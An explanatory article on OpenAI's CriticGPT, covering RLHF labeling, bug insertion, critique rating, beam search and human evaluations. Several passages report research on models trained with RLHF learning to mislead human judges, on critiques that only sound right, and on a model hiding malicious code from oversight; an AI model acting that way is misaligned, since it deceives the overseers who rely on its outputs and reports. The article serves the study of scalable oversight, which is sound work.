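# CriticGPT and Model-Written Critiques in Human Labeling

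## Why OpenAI trained a model to criticize ChatGPT's answers

CriticGPT is a language model that looks for errors in computer code and describes them in short written comments. OpenAI trained it from GPT-4, the family of models that then powered its chatbot, ChatGPT. On June 27, 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* presented the model as an aid for people who review ChatGPT's code. The company added that it had started work on giving similar models to the contractors whose ratings it uses to train ChatGPT.

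These contractors, whom OpenAI also calls "AI trainers", rate, critique and write answers. Their mistakes matter more than a reviewer's usually do because OpenAI uses their ratings to train ChatGPT.

### From a rating to a reward

A freshly trained language model predicts the next word of internet text, and nothing in that training makes it truthful or useful to the person typing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) set out the procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The rest runs in four steps:

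1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. A contractor compares them and records which is better. That recorded judgment is a label.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should come out higher for the answers contractors prefer.
4. The original model, now called the policy, writes fresh answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

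Nobody needs to look at the answers in step four. The contractors influence this step only through the reward model, which roughly copies their judgment, including its errors. The method also improves a model a lot for the amount of human labor it takes. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), and OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

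A small program shows how an error gets through. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the technical paper on CriticGPT, borrowed a task from a study of code security by Neil Perry and colleagues. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but never a file outside the directory "/safedir". Cut down to its working lines, ChatGPT's answer was this:

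```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

The second line turns the path into a full address, and the third checks whether that address begins with "/safedir". A contractor testing the function would see it correctly open "/safedir/notes.txt" and block "/etc/passwd". It would even block "/safedir/../etc/passwd", a well-known trick for getting out of a directory, because `abspath` resolves the two dots before the check runs. But the function would also open "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", which is outside the directory, because that address begins with "/safedir" too.

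Suppose the contractor sees this answer beside a longer one that avoids the bug by comparing whole directory names. Both pass all three trials, and the contractor picks the shorter one. The reward model then trains on an example that ranks the faulty check above the sound one. One bad label has little effect, and random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But when most contractors miss the same bug, the reward model learns to consistently score code with that bug higher, which rewards the policy for writing it.

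Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their pilot study, people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. To imitate such a judge, they trained a small coding model with a reward for programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training, with ten minutes per program and the freedom to run their own tests. They approved the later programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the share of correct programs had barely risen, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The later programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

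That experiment used a hand-built substitute for a reward model because there were too few human ratings of such programs to train one. Its scores correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

### The case for a critic

RLHF can work because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed this in their research program for "many tasks", with exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where anyone who knows enough to grade the answer could have given it. They argued that judging is again easier than producing once the judge also asks for an explanation.

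Jan Leike, the first author, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and became the main advocate there of the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He defended it in his December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* with examples from sport, consumer goods and science. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, and separate committees agreed on acceptance 77 percent of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the conference rejects most papers, and two committees accepting at random at the same rate would also agree more often than not. Leike named some exceptions, including code that might contain something malicious. A reviewer cannot safely run such a program to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden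 flaw.

Judging an answer can become too hard for human contractors even when it remains easier than producing one. OpenAI noted in its announcement that ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model improves. McAleese and colleagues write that models will keep getting more intelligent, but "[h]uman intelligence will not." RLHF therefore reaches its limit when contractors can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

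The proposed way past the ceiling is to give the human judge an AI assistant. Leike told Filan in a July 2023 podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that scalable oversight is the set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. The simplest of these is a critic, which reads a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out problems in the answer. CriticGPT attaches each comment to the passage it concerns. In recursive reward modeling, a larger scheme that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person working with one assistant can train a stronger assistant, which then helps with harder judgments. CriticGPT implements only the first of those steps.

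This also assumes that people can check a flaw more easily than they can find it. For example, CriticGPT commented on the `startswith` line in the "/safedir" function, warning that a user could get past the check with a similarly named directory or with a symlink, a file that points to another file. A contractor who would never have thought of "/safedir_private" can create such a directory, run the function and see the result within a minute or two.

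In the same comment, CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, a Python function that compares paths directory by directory, "or a more robust method". Used as CriticGPT wrote it, `commonpath` fixes the similar-name vulnerability but not the symlink one, because neither it nor `abspath` follows a symlink to its real destination. A contractor who confirmed the first problem but didn't check the suggested fix would give a good rating to code that is still unsafe.

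Filan raised a deeper objection in the interview. People rate the critiques too, so training might produce critiques that sound right to the raters, who would then rely on them to judge everything else. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to settle it by experiment, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight method catches it. He also described preliminary trials in which people who could not program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help, and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions." So the assumption can hold only for judges who already know something about the subject, and only for the flaws a critic mentions. When a critic overlooks a bug, the contractor still has to find it without help, and may be more confident in the code than before.

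Developers have less need for a code critic than they did in 2024. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes how they now train models on mathematics and code with automatic verifiers, such as unit tests, which grade each answer without a contractor. But a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, and one that lacks a similarly named directory would pass the "/safedir" function, just as the contractor did. For work that no program can grade, Ye and Benton distinguish two difficulties. Some outputs are too hard for any person to judge. Experts can judge others, but models produce them far faster than experts can read them.

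Even people who share this outlook disagree about how close models are to producing work that humans can't evaluate. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate models' output unaided. Leike, by then at Anthropic, a rival developer, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that "we can still read and understand their outputs". The two statements are compatible if "we" means specialists and "typical people" means roughly the contractors who do the rating. Leike also reported that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and had made little progress.

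### The Superalignment team

CriticGPT came out of OpenAI's August 2022 plan for aligning AI, or making AI systems act as people intend. The plan called for training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. OpenAI cited an early experiment in which model-written criticism helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. It also acknowledged that even slight biases in an assistant could grow when people rely on it to evaluate other models.

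In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the alignment of systems much smarter than people within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability that would do most of the research. Scalable oversight would provide its training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

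This goal explains why a safety team worked on debugging. An automated researcher would spend much of its time programming, so someone would have to check its code. McAleese and colleagues also gave two practical reasons. People already used ChatGPT to write software, where a bug can compromise a live system, and reviewers can settle whether a reported bug is real more easily than they can settle a disagreement about open-ended conversation.

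The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also faulted OpenAI for devoting too little computing power to controlling future systems. Chief executive Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do", and president Greg Brockman defended its willingness to delay releases over safety concerns (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*). OpenAI told reporters that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, which *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (Bloomberg, 2024) described as effectively dissolving it.

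The CriticGPT paper appeared about six weeks later. It describes the research as joint work of the "superalignment scalable oversight team", and according to a footnote, Leike did his part while still at OpenAI. The company had just dissolved that team as a separate unit when it announced its plan to use the team's critics in labeling.

### What can go wrong in a critique

A critic can miss real problems, and it can also report hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. A hallucinated bug is a reported problem that does not exist. For example, CriticGPT would have hallucinated a bug if it had warned that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets past the check, because `abspath` has already resolved the two dots. On the form contractors used to rate critiques, this is a "fake problem". A nitpick is a true but trivial complaint, which OpenAI describes as small and unhelpful.

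Real comments do not always fit neatly into one category. Further down the same "/safedir" answer, CriticGPT criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which is true but hardly matters because the user never mentioned writing. The same comment then warned against opening files "without a specific mode", although the line it was attached to specifies the mode "r". The comment therefore started as a nitpick and ended as something close to a hallucinated bug. McAleese and colleagues noted alongside the example that CriticGPT had caught a security flaw but overstated the other issues.

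"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also prints a critique of an encryption program and says that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, without revealing which. The more likely candidate is a complaint about an import. CriticGPT claimed that the pycryptodome library prefers the name "Cryptodome" to "Crypto", but the package installs itself under "Crypto". Most contractors would have to look that up, which is much more work than running a function on a made-up directory.

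Precision and recall put numbers on the two kinds of failure:

- Precision = real problems reported ÷ all problems reported
- Recall = real problems reported ÷ all real problems in the answer

If the similar-name hole and the symlink hole are the only real problems in the "/safedir" function, a critique that reports only the similar name has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. A critique that also reports the symlink and raises the false alarm about the two dots has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds. On this strict count, a nitpick does not lower precision because it is true, although McAleese and colleagues sometimes group nitpicks with hallucinated bugs when they discuss precision.

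In labeling, missed flaws and false alarms can do the same damage. A contractor who misses a flaw may prefer the faulty function, and one who believes a false alarm may mark down the sound one. The reward model then learns from either mistake. Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of every real problem in a program, and nobody has such a list for ordinary ChatGPT answers.

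## How CriticGPT was built

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, as it had trained ChatGPT, but the contractors rated critiques instead of answers. McAleese and colleagues also had contractors insert bugs into the programs by hand before any rating, and used a search procedure after training to build each critique from many samples.

CriticGPT learned from short programs from OpenAI's own labeling work, nearly all taken from ChatGPT's answers to questions in the RLHF pipeline. The researchers kept an answer if at least half of its lines were Python, then took its largest block of code and threw away the text around it, including ChatGPT's explanations.

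### Inserting a bug

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the first step with a user who wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer builds n separate empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor rewrites the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions print `[[], [], []]`, but the altered one creates a single list and refers to it three times. Appending 7 to the first list therefore gives `[[7], [], []]` in the original and `[[7], [7], [7]]` in the altered version. The contractor then explains the fault's cause and effect as if they had found it in a code review.

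Before submitting the bug, the contractor runs a critic on the altered program. In the illustration, the critique contains only a nitpick, that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, so the contractor submits the bug. If the critic had caught the shared list, the contractor would have had to write a subtler bug. Each bug had to be one that the critic missed in at least one of three sampled critiques.

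This rule is easy to satisfy, because a bug fails the check only if all three critiques mention it. If a critic mentions a bug with probability *p* each time, the bug fails with probability *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time therefore passes about 88 percent of the time, and one that it catches nine times in ten still passes 27 percent of the time. OpenAI also did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both researchers and critics to find. They updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

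The drawback of asking people to invent bugs is that theirs differ from the ones language models make. Leike told Filan on the podcast AXRP that asking people was the simplest method, but that a model should eventually create the flaws instead because they would be closer to those AI systems produce. McAleese and colleagues left using a model for this to future work.

Other researchers have since trained models to insert bugs, but for benchmarks of bug fixing. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model that learned from pairs of correct and faulty programs, all written by people. It outputs a diff, which lists the deleted, inserted and unchanged lines, rather than the buggy program. The model saves labor, but because it imitates typical human mistakes, its bugs are no closer to a language model's own.

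*BugPilot* (2025) bears more directly on that mismatch. It compares bugs that coding agents introduced on purpose with bugs they introduced by accident while adding features to software. A model trained to fix the accidental bugs did 2 percent better with half as many training examples. This suggests that CriticGPT might have learned more from an equal number of natural bugs, although CriticGPT was trained to describe bugs rather than fix them. However, someone would first have had to find the natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers.

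### Rating the critiques

The contractor who had inserted the bug next saw four critiques of the altered program side by side. Three came from models. The fourth, the "gold" critique, consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure":

| What the score measures | Question on the form | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Does it point out the inserted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
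| Comprehensiveness | Did it miss any clear and severe problem? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Nitpicks | Does it contain at least one? | No | Yes |
| Hallucinated bugs | Does it contain at least one "fake problem"? | No | Yes |
| Concision | How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| Overall quality | How good is it next to the other three? | Worst | Best |

If a program had several inserted bugs, the contractor answered the inclusion question for each one. For the overall score, OpenAI told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. Contractors also had to explain their scores in writing. A more experienced colleague reviewed a random share of the tasks, 14 percent for the median contractor.

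Labelers use the form to record whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, but not how many. A critique with five fake problems can therefore get the same mark on that item as a critique with one, and only the overall score can reflect the difference.

A critique's scores for inclusion and comprehensiveness can also differ. The answer in the illustration has a second function, `reverse_list`, which uses the slice `[:-1:]`. That drops the list's last item; reversing the list would take `[::-1]`. This may just be a mistake in the illustration, but in a real answer, a critique that identified the shared list and missed the broken reversal should get a 7 for inclusion and a low score for comprehensiveness.

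Contractors did not know which model had written a critique, but they almost certainly recognized their own. They typically scored their gold critiques higher than independent raters later did, although they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive. This bias may have affected what the critic learned. Gold critiques averaged 126 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 310 for the model critiques alongside them, so inflated scores for gold critiques would have taught the reward model to favor shorter critiques. For its evaluations, OpenAI made sure that nobody rated their own work.

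### Why a known bug helps

For part of the data, contractors filled in most of the same form for unmodified ChatGPT code, but McAleese and colleagues had several reasons not to rely on that. Many ChatGPT answers contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little. When an answer does contain one, the contractor has to check claims that may be obscure and notice what each critique left out. A contractor who can't do that may reward style instead. A contractor who inserted the bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. A ready-made collection of bugs would have offered the same advantage, but its code would have looked less like a language model's.

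Leike had a more ambitious reason for planting flaws. He told Filan that they make it possible to measure oversight on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. The original answer only has to be better than the altered one, and the experimenter knows it is because they made the altered one worse. Leike at first called this ground truth, but withdrew the term when Filan questioned it. If a model inserts the flaw, someone still has to verify that the change made the answer worse, which Leike expected to be much easier than finding the flaw.

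Earlier work gave OpenAI reason to doubt that people would agree about critiques without such help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had contractors compare model-written critiques of summaries. The contractors agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported a similar rate, 73 percent, among labelers who compared ordinary answers.

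McAleese and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently raters judged critiques of code with inserted bugs. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was significantly higher for whether a critique included the known bug than for whether it was comprehensive, had a nitpick or hallucinated a problem.

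When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they often disagreed about which they preferred if the code was low-rated ChatGPT output with no bug specified. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

In that comparison, the programs differ as well as the instructions. Inserted bugs are more severe on average than the ones contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code, and raters may find it easier to agree about a severe bug even without a description. Raters can also agree without being accurate. Two raters who read the same description will usually agree on whether a critique matches it, even if the program has a worse bug that neither has noticed.

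### Training the reward model and the critic

The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The inserted bug therefore influenced it only indirectly, by changing which critiques contractors ranked highest. McAleese and colleagues say that their pipeline resembles ChatGPT's, and the InstructGPT paper shows how this step works there. For each pair of answers, the reward model produces two scores, and training reduces the loss

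loss = −log σ(*r*_better − *r*_worse), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The difference between two texts' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 point predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring text about 73 percent of the time. Ranking four critiques together yields six pairs.

When the reward model later scores a critique of a new program, it has no bug description to check it against, so it can only use what it learned from the examples about how good critiques differ from bad ones. A critique that resembles a good one closely enough will score highly whether or not the bug is real, which is Filan's objection about critiques that merely sound right.

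The critic was then trained with PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward than expected and less likely when they earn less. It keeps each update small by removing any incentive to shift a choice's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent. Every prompt in this stage was a request for a critique, drawn from the reward model's dataset.

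McAleese and colleagues report the size of the training data in tokens. Dividing their totals by their averages gives roughly 7,300 programs with inserted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones, with about three model critiques for each altered program and four for each unmodified one. For comparison, InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for 33,000 prompts. By the same estimate, altered programs made up about 56 percent of CriticGPT's training programs, though the paper describes them as the "large majority" of the training data. Altered programs averaged 396 tokens, and one in twenty was longer than 660. OpenAI collected the data over several months, using critics of various sizes and versions, and combined it into one training set.

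CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the study started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a GPT-4 model, and so did their reward models. A stronger base model therefore cannot explain any advantage CriticGPT has as a critic. CriticGPT's fine-tuning also used less computing power than ChatGPT's. Their training still overlapped, because the critic's reward model trained on all the critique comparisons plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed.

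To test whether the inserted bugs mattered, the researchers also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on inserted bugs and on detected bugs, the natural errors that an earlier contractor had caught. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters' disagreement about unmodified code produced a worse reward model, which produced a worse critic.

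The result for detected bugs is the more informative of the two. A critic trained on altered code should do better on altered code. The critic trained on unmodified code should have had the advantage on natural errors, but it still did worse.

However, GPT-4 did the scoring in this experiment, using an automated copy of the human evaluation, and the researchers did not follow up with human raters. GPT-4 is from the same family as the critics, so it may miss the same errors or favor their style. The explanation is also less certain than the result, because leaving out the altered programs removes more than half of the training programs, by the count above, and most of the severe bugs. Either loss could make a critic worse even if raters agreed perfectly, and the paper does not mention matching the two training sets in size.

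### Searching for a longer critique

The trained critic tended to be cautious. It made few false complaints but also left real problems out. OpenAI's remedy was Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which makes the critic keep looking and then uses the reward model to choose among the results. It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a quotation from the program. The paper calls the quotation a highlight. The search runs as follows:

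1. Begin the critique with the characters that open a quotation, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample *n* = 4 continuations.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best *k* = 2.
3. Remove the marker that ends each kept critique, along with its last paragraph if that contains no quotation. Open another quotation and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been *d* = 4 rounds.
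5. From the critiques of all rounds, choose the one with the highest value of rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights.

Here rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quotations. Step 3 discards lines such as "These issues need to be rectified", which otherwise tend to end a critique. The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, giving 8 more, so the total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

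The length bonus applies only in the final choice of critique. Suppose the search on the "/safedir" function from the previous section produced two critiques, with scores invented for this example. Critique A contains one comment, about similarly named directories. Critique B contains the same comment, another about the symlink problem, and the false alarm about the two dots.

| | Highlights | rm_score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
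|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 1 | 1.5 | **1.6** | 2.0 |
| Critique B | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | **2.4** |

B has two more highlights and a score 0.6 lower, so it wins once the modifier exceeds 0.3. Raising the modifier from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore selects B, which catches the symlink problem but adds a false alarm, so recall improves and precision falls. The bonus grows with each highlight, whether or not the comment on it is true, so only the reward model's score keeps a critique padded with false alarms from winning.

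OpenAI tried four values of the modifier, based on the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of sampled critique lengths. At these settings, the trained critic's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. "CriticGPT" normally means the version that averages four. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never very precise, so the search could not replace the critic's training.

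Engineers can change the modifier without retraining anything, so they can easily adapt a critic to a particular labeling job. But McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting to use. To find out, they would have had to collect labels with critics at several settings, train a separate ChatGPT on each set of labels and compare the resulting models, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

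OpenAI's later code reviewer makes the same trade-off through written instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe guidelines that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Maja Trębacz had also devised FSBS. The 2025 article says that CriticGPT shaped the newer methods but "was designed for simpler tasks", and it states what a comment is worth:

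value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a certain bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about that bug is then worth making if it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right. A nitpick that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right. FSBS gives both comments the same bonus, so only the reward model's scores distinguish them.

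### How much of the model's knowledge reaches the critique

A critic can fail to mention a bug because the model doesn't detect it, or because the model has the relevant information but leaves it out of the critique. Saunders and colleagues proposed separating these cases by comparing a model's critiques with its performance as a discriminator, a classifier that only judges whether an answer is flawed. If the model does better as a discriminator, it has information that its critiques leave out. This difference in performance is called the discriminator–critique gap.

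Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between the discriminator and the critiques by using each to choose between two answers to the same question. A person judged how valid and severe each critique was. The discriminator made better choices on summaries, and its lead stayed roughly constant as models grew. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test, so the gap depends on the task.

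Leike considered a large gap "very worrying" because many problems would then escape human oversight. A small gap would offer some reassurance against sabotage, because if one copy of a model had hidden malicious code in a program, a second copy would presumably detect it and write a critique about it.

Leike acknowledged that this depends on a discriminator being able to extract what is in the model, but he thought there was good reason to believe it could. Training a discriminator can adjust every weight in the network, so the discriminator can draw on information stored anywhere in it. He argued that if a single neuron indicated whether code was bad, the number of examples needed to find that neuron would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A billion neurons would require about thirty yes-or-no examples. He added that real models do not work this way.

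McAleese and colleagues tested the assumption by training discriminators of different sizes on pairs of good and bad code. They added a large amount of code from other sources to make the discriminators as strong as possible. Each discriminator had to judge whether someone had altered a program, with altered and unaltered programs counting equally. Small models had low accuracy, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The small models' poor results also ruled out the worry that contractors had left superficial traces when inserting bugs, because a small model could have learned to spot them.

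The researchers then took the 10 percent of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54 percent of them. If the discriminator had captured all of the model's knowledge, critics should seldom have found bugs in programs that the discriminator confidently rated as sound. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract "what the model knows". Without a reliable upper limit on that knowledge, they could not say what fraction of it the critiques convey, and they left the question to future work.

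The 54 percent may overstate the discriminator's failure. Saunders and colleagues had pointed out that a critic can raise complaints it has little confidence in, because a person later picks out the valid ones. A critique with four comments has four chances to hit the inserted bug, while the discriminator gives one verdict on the whole program, so some of the catches could be guesses. To check, one could run the same critics on the original programs and count how often they make the same complaint about code without the bug.

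Even a reliable measurement of the gap on these programs would not have settled Leike's sabotage case. He argued that a model that planted a flaw must have the information needed to recognize it. But contractors planted the bugs in CriticGPT's data, so the model might not have been able to recognize them all. If it didn't mention a bug, the bug might simply have been too hard for it to find.

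## Tests of the critic alone on known bugs

To find out whether the training had worked, McAleese and colleagues compared critiques of programs that each had a known bug. Some critiques came from CriticGPT, some from ordinary ChatGPT with the same prompt, and some from contractors working without a model. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones on both test sets, but by a much wider margin on inserted bugs than on detected ones.

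### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

The researchers kept some of the inserted bugs out of training and used them as one test set. They also tested on detected bugs, which are ChatGPT's own mistakes. These came from programming answers in the labeling pipeline that a contractor had scored low while clearly describing a problem.

Inserted bugs were harder and more severe than detected ones. Raters gave them higher severity scores and less often judged human critiques of them to be comprehensive.

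Much of that difference comes from how the bugs were collected. Contractors tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss, so the inserted set leans toward bugs that models overlook. The detected set leans toward bugs that people notice, because it contains only bugs that a person caught. Neither set includes the errors ChatGPT made that no contractor caught, which are the ones where labelers most need a critic.

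So these tests don't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the opposite when 12 recent models reviewed short hardware designs. Each model judged two versions of 42 designs, one with an error that a language model had made while writing the code and one with a synthetic error, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the natural error in 28 of 504 reviews and the synthetic error in 9 of 504. A simulator had exposed the natural errors, so the test could include errors that no person had noticed, and nobody had tried to make the synthetic ones subtle.

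### From four critiques to a win rate

Contractors again scored critiques four at a time, without knowing their source and with the original description of the bug at hand. The researchers then compared the 1-to-7 scores in pairs. The critique with the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Contractors score more consistently within a group of four than across groups, so these comparisons are less noisy than average scores. But the win rate measures only how often one critic does better, because a 7 against a 6 counts the same as a 7 against a 1.

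The blinding was probably imperfect. People working alone wrote shorter critiques than the models did, so an experienced rater could often have guessed which critique a person had written.

McAleese and colleagues summarized the contests with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They chose a rating *R* for each critic so that this formula fitted the results as closely as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

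The win rate predicted from two Elo ratings depends only on the difference between them. It is 50 percent for equal ratings, 64 percent for a lead of 100 points, and 76 percent for a lead of 200. A win rate *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points, so a win rate of 62.8 percent corresponds to a lead of about 91 points, and 80 percent to about 241.

### What the contractors preferred

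On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. CriticGPT ranked first, ChatGPT second and the human critics last, both in overall preference and in the share of inserted bugs caught. The paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart, but it reports that both models caught many more bugs than the contractors. ChatGPT did this with only a prompt and no training as a critic.

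The margins were smaller on detected bugs, for which the paper prints exact win rates. The last two columns of this table convert them with the formulas in this section:

| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate | Paper's 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over human critiques | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% | 91 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% | 90 |

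A 69 percent interval is unusual. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 68 percent of outcomes fall within one standard error of the mean, so the paper's intervals extend roughly one standard error each way. Many readers will assume they extend about two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the usual formula for a 95 percent interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval from 60.5 to 65.1 extends 2.3 points either side of the mean, so the 95 percent interval extends about 4.5 points, from 58 to 67. CriticGPT still beats an even split in both comparisons at 95 percent.

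These intervals could also be too narrow if they don't account for related comparisons. McAleese and colleagues calculated them with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. An ordinary bootstrap treats every comparison as independent. But one contractor rates many critiques, and several comparisons can concern the same program, so a single odd rater or program can affect many data points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. If it tripled here, the 95 percent interval for CriticGPT against people would run from just under 50 percent to 76 percent and would no longer rule out an even split. McAleese and colleagues don't say whether their bootstrap allowed for groups.

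The two win rates also imply that ChatGPT and the human critics should be almost exactly level on detected bugs, since CriticGPT led the human critics by 91 points and led ChatGPT by 90. The paper doesn't discuss this comparison. The estimate is rough, and given the uncertainty in both figures, ChatGPT could win anywhere from about 42 to 58 percent of contests with people. Contractors clearly preferred ChatGPT to people on inserted bugs, even though it lacked CriticGPT's training. On natural bugs it may have had no advantage over people, and CriticGPT's training seems to have mattered more.

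McAleese and colleagues also estimated how much additional computing power would match the effect of that training. By naive extrapolation, pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would need about 30 times as much compute to produce a model that caught bugs as well as CriticGPT without its search procedure. The estimate assumes that gains from additional pretraining would continue at the same rate well beyond the models the researchers had. It also compares a model trained for one job with general-purpose models, so it measures the benefit of specializing and is weak evidence about general ability.

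On inserted bugs, CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT may be partly due to the many bugs that contractors wrote to get past ChatGPT. Testing ChatGPT on bugs chosen because it had missed them makes it look worse. The bugs aimed at an early CriticGPT have the opposite effect, and the paper doesn't give the proportions. The detected bugs don't have this problem, so the 62.7 percent figure is the more trustworthy of the two comparisons with ChatGPT.

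### How good were the human critics?

The human critics came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4 percent, typically because the task was broken or wasn't in English.

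Even under these fairly generous conditions, the contractors caught fewer inserted bugs than the models. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why and gave three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

The main reason for the gap, then, has as much to do with how people worked as with what they could find. A contractor who writes up one serious problem and stops has done a reasonable code review, but is less likely to mention the particular bug in the test than one who lists several. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by asking for more comments, though people would presumably have made more false claims too.

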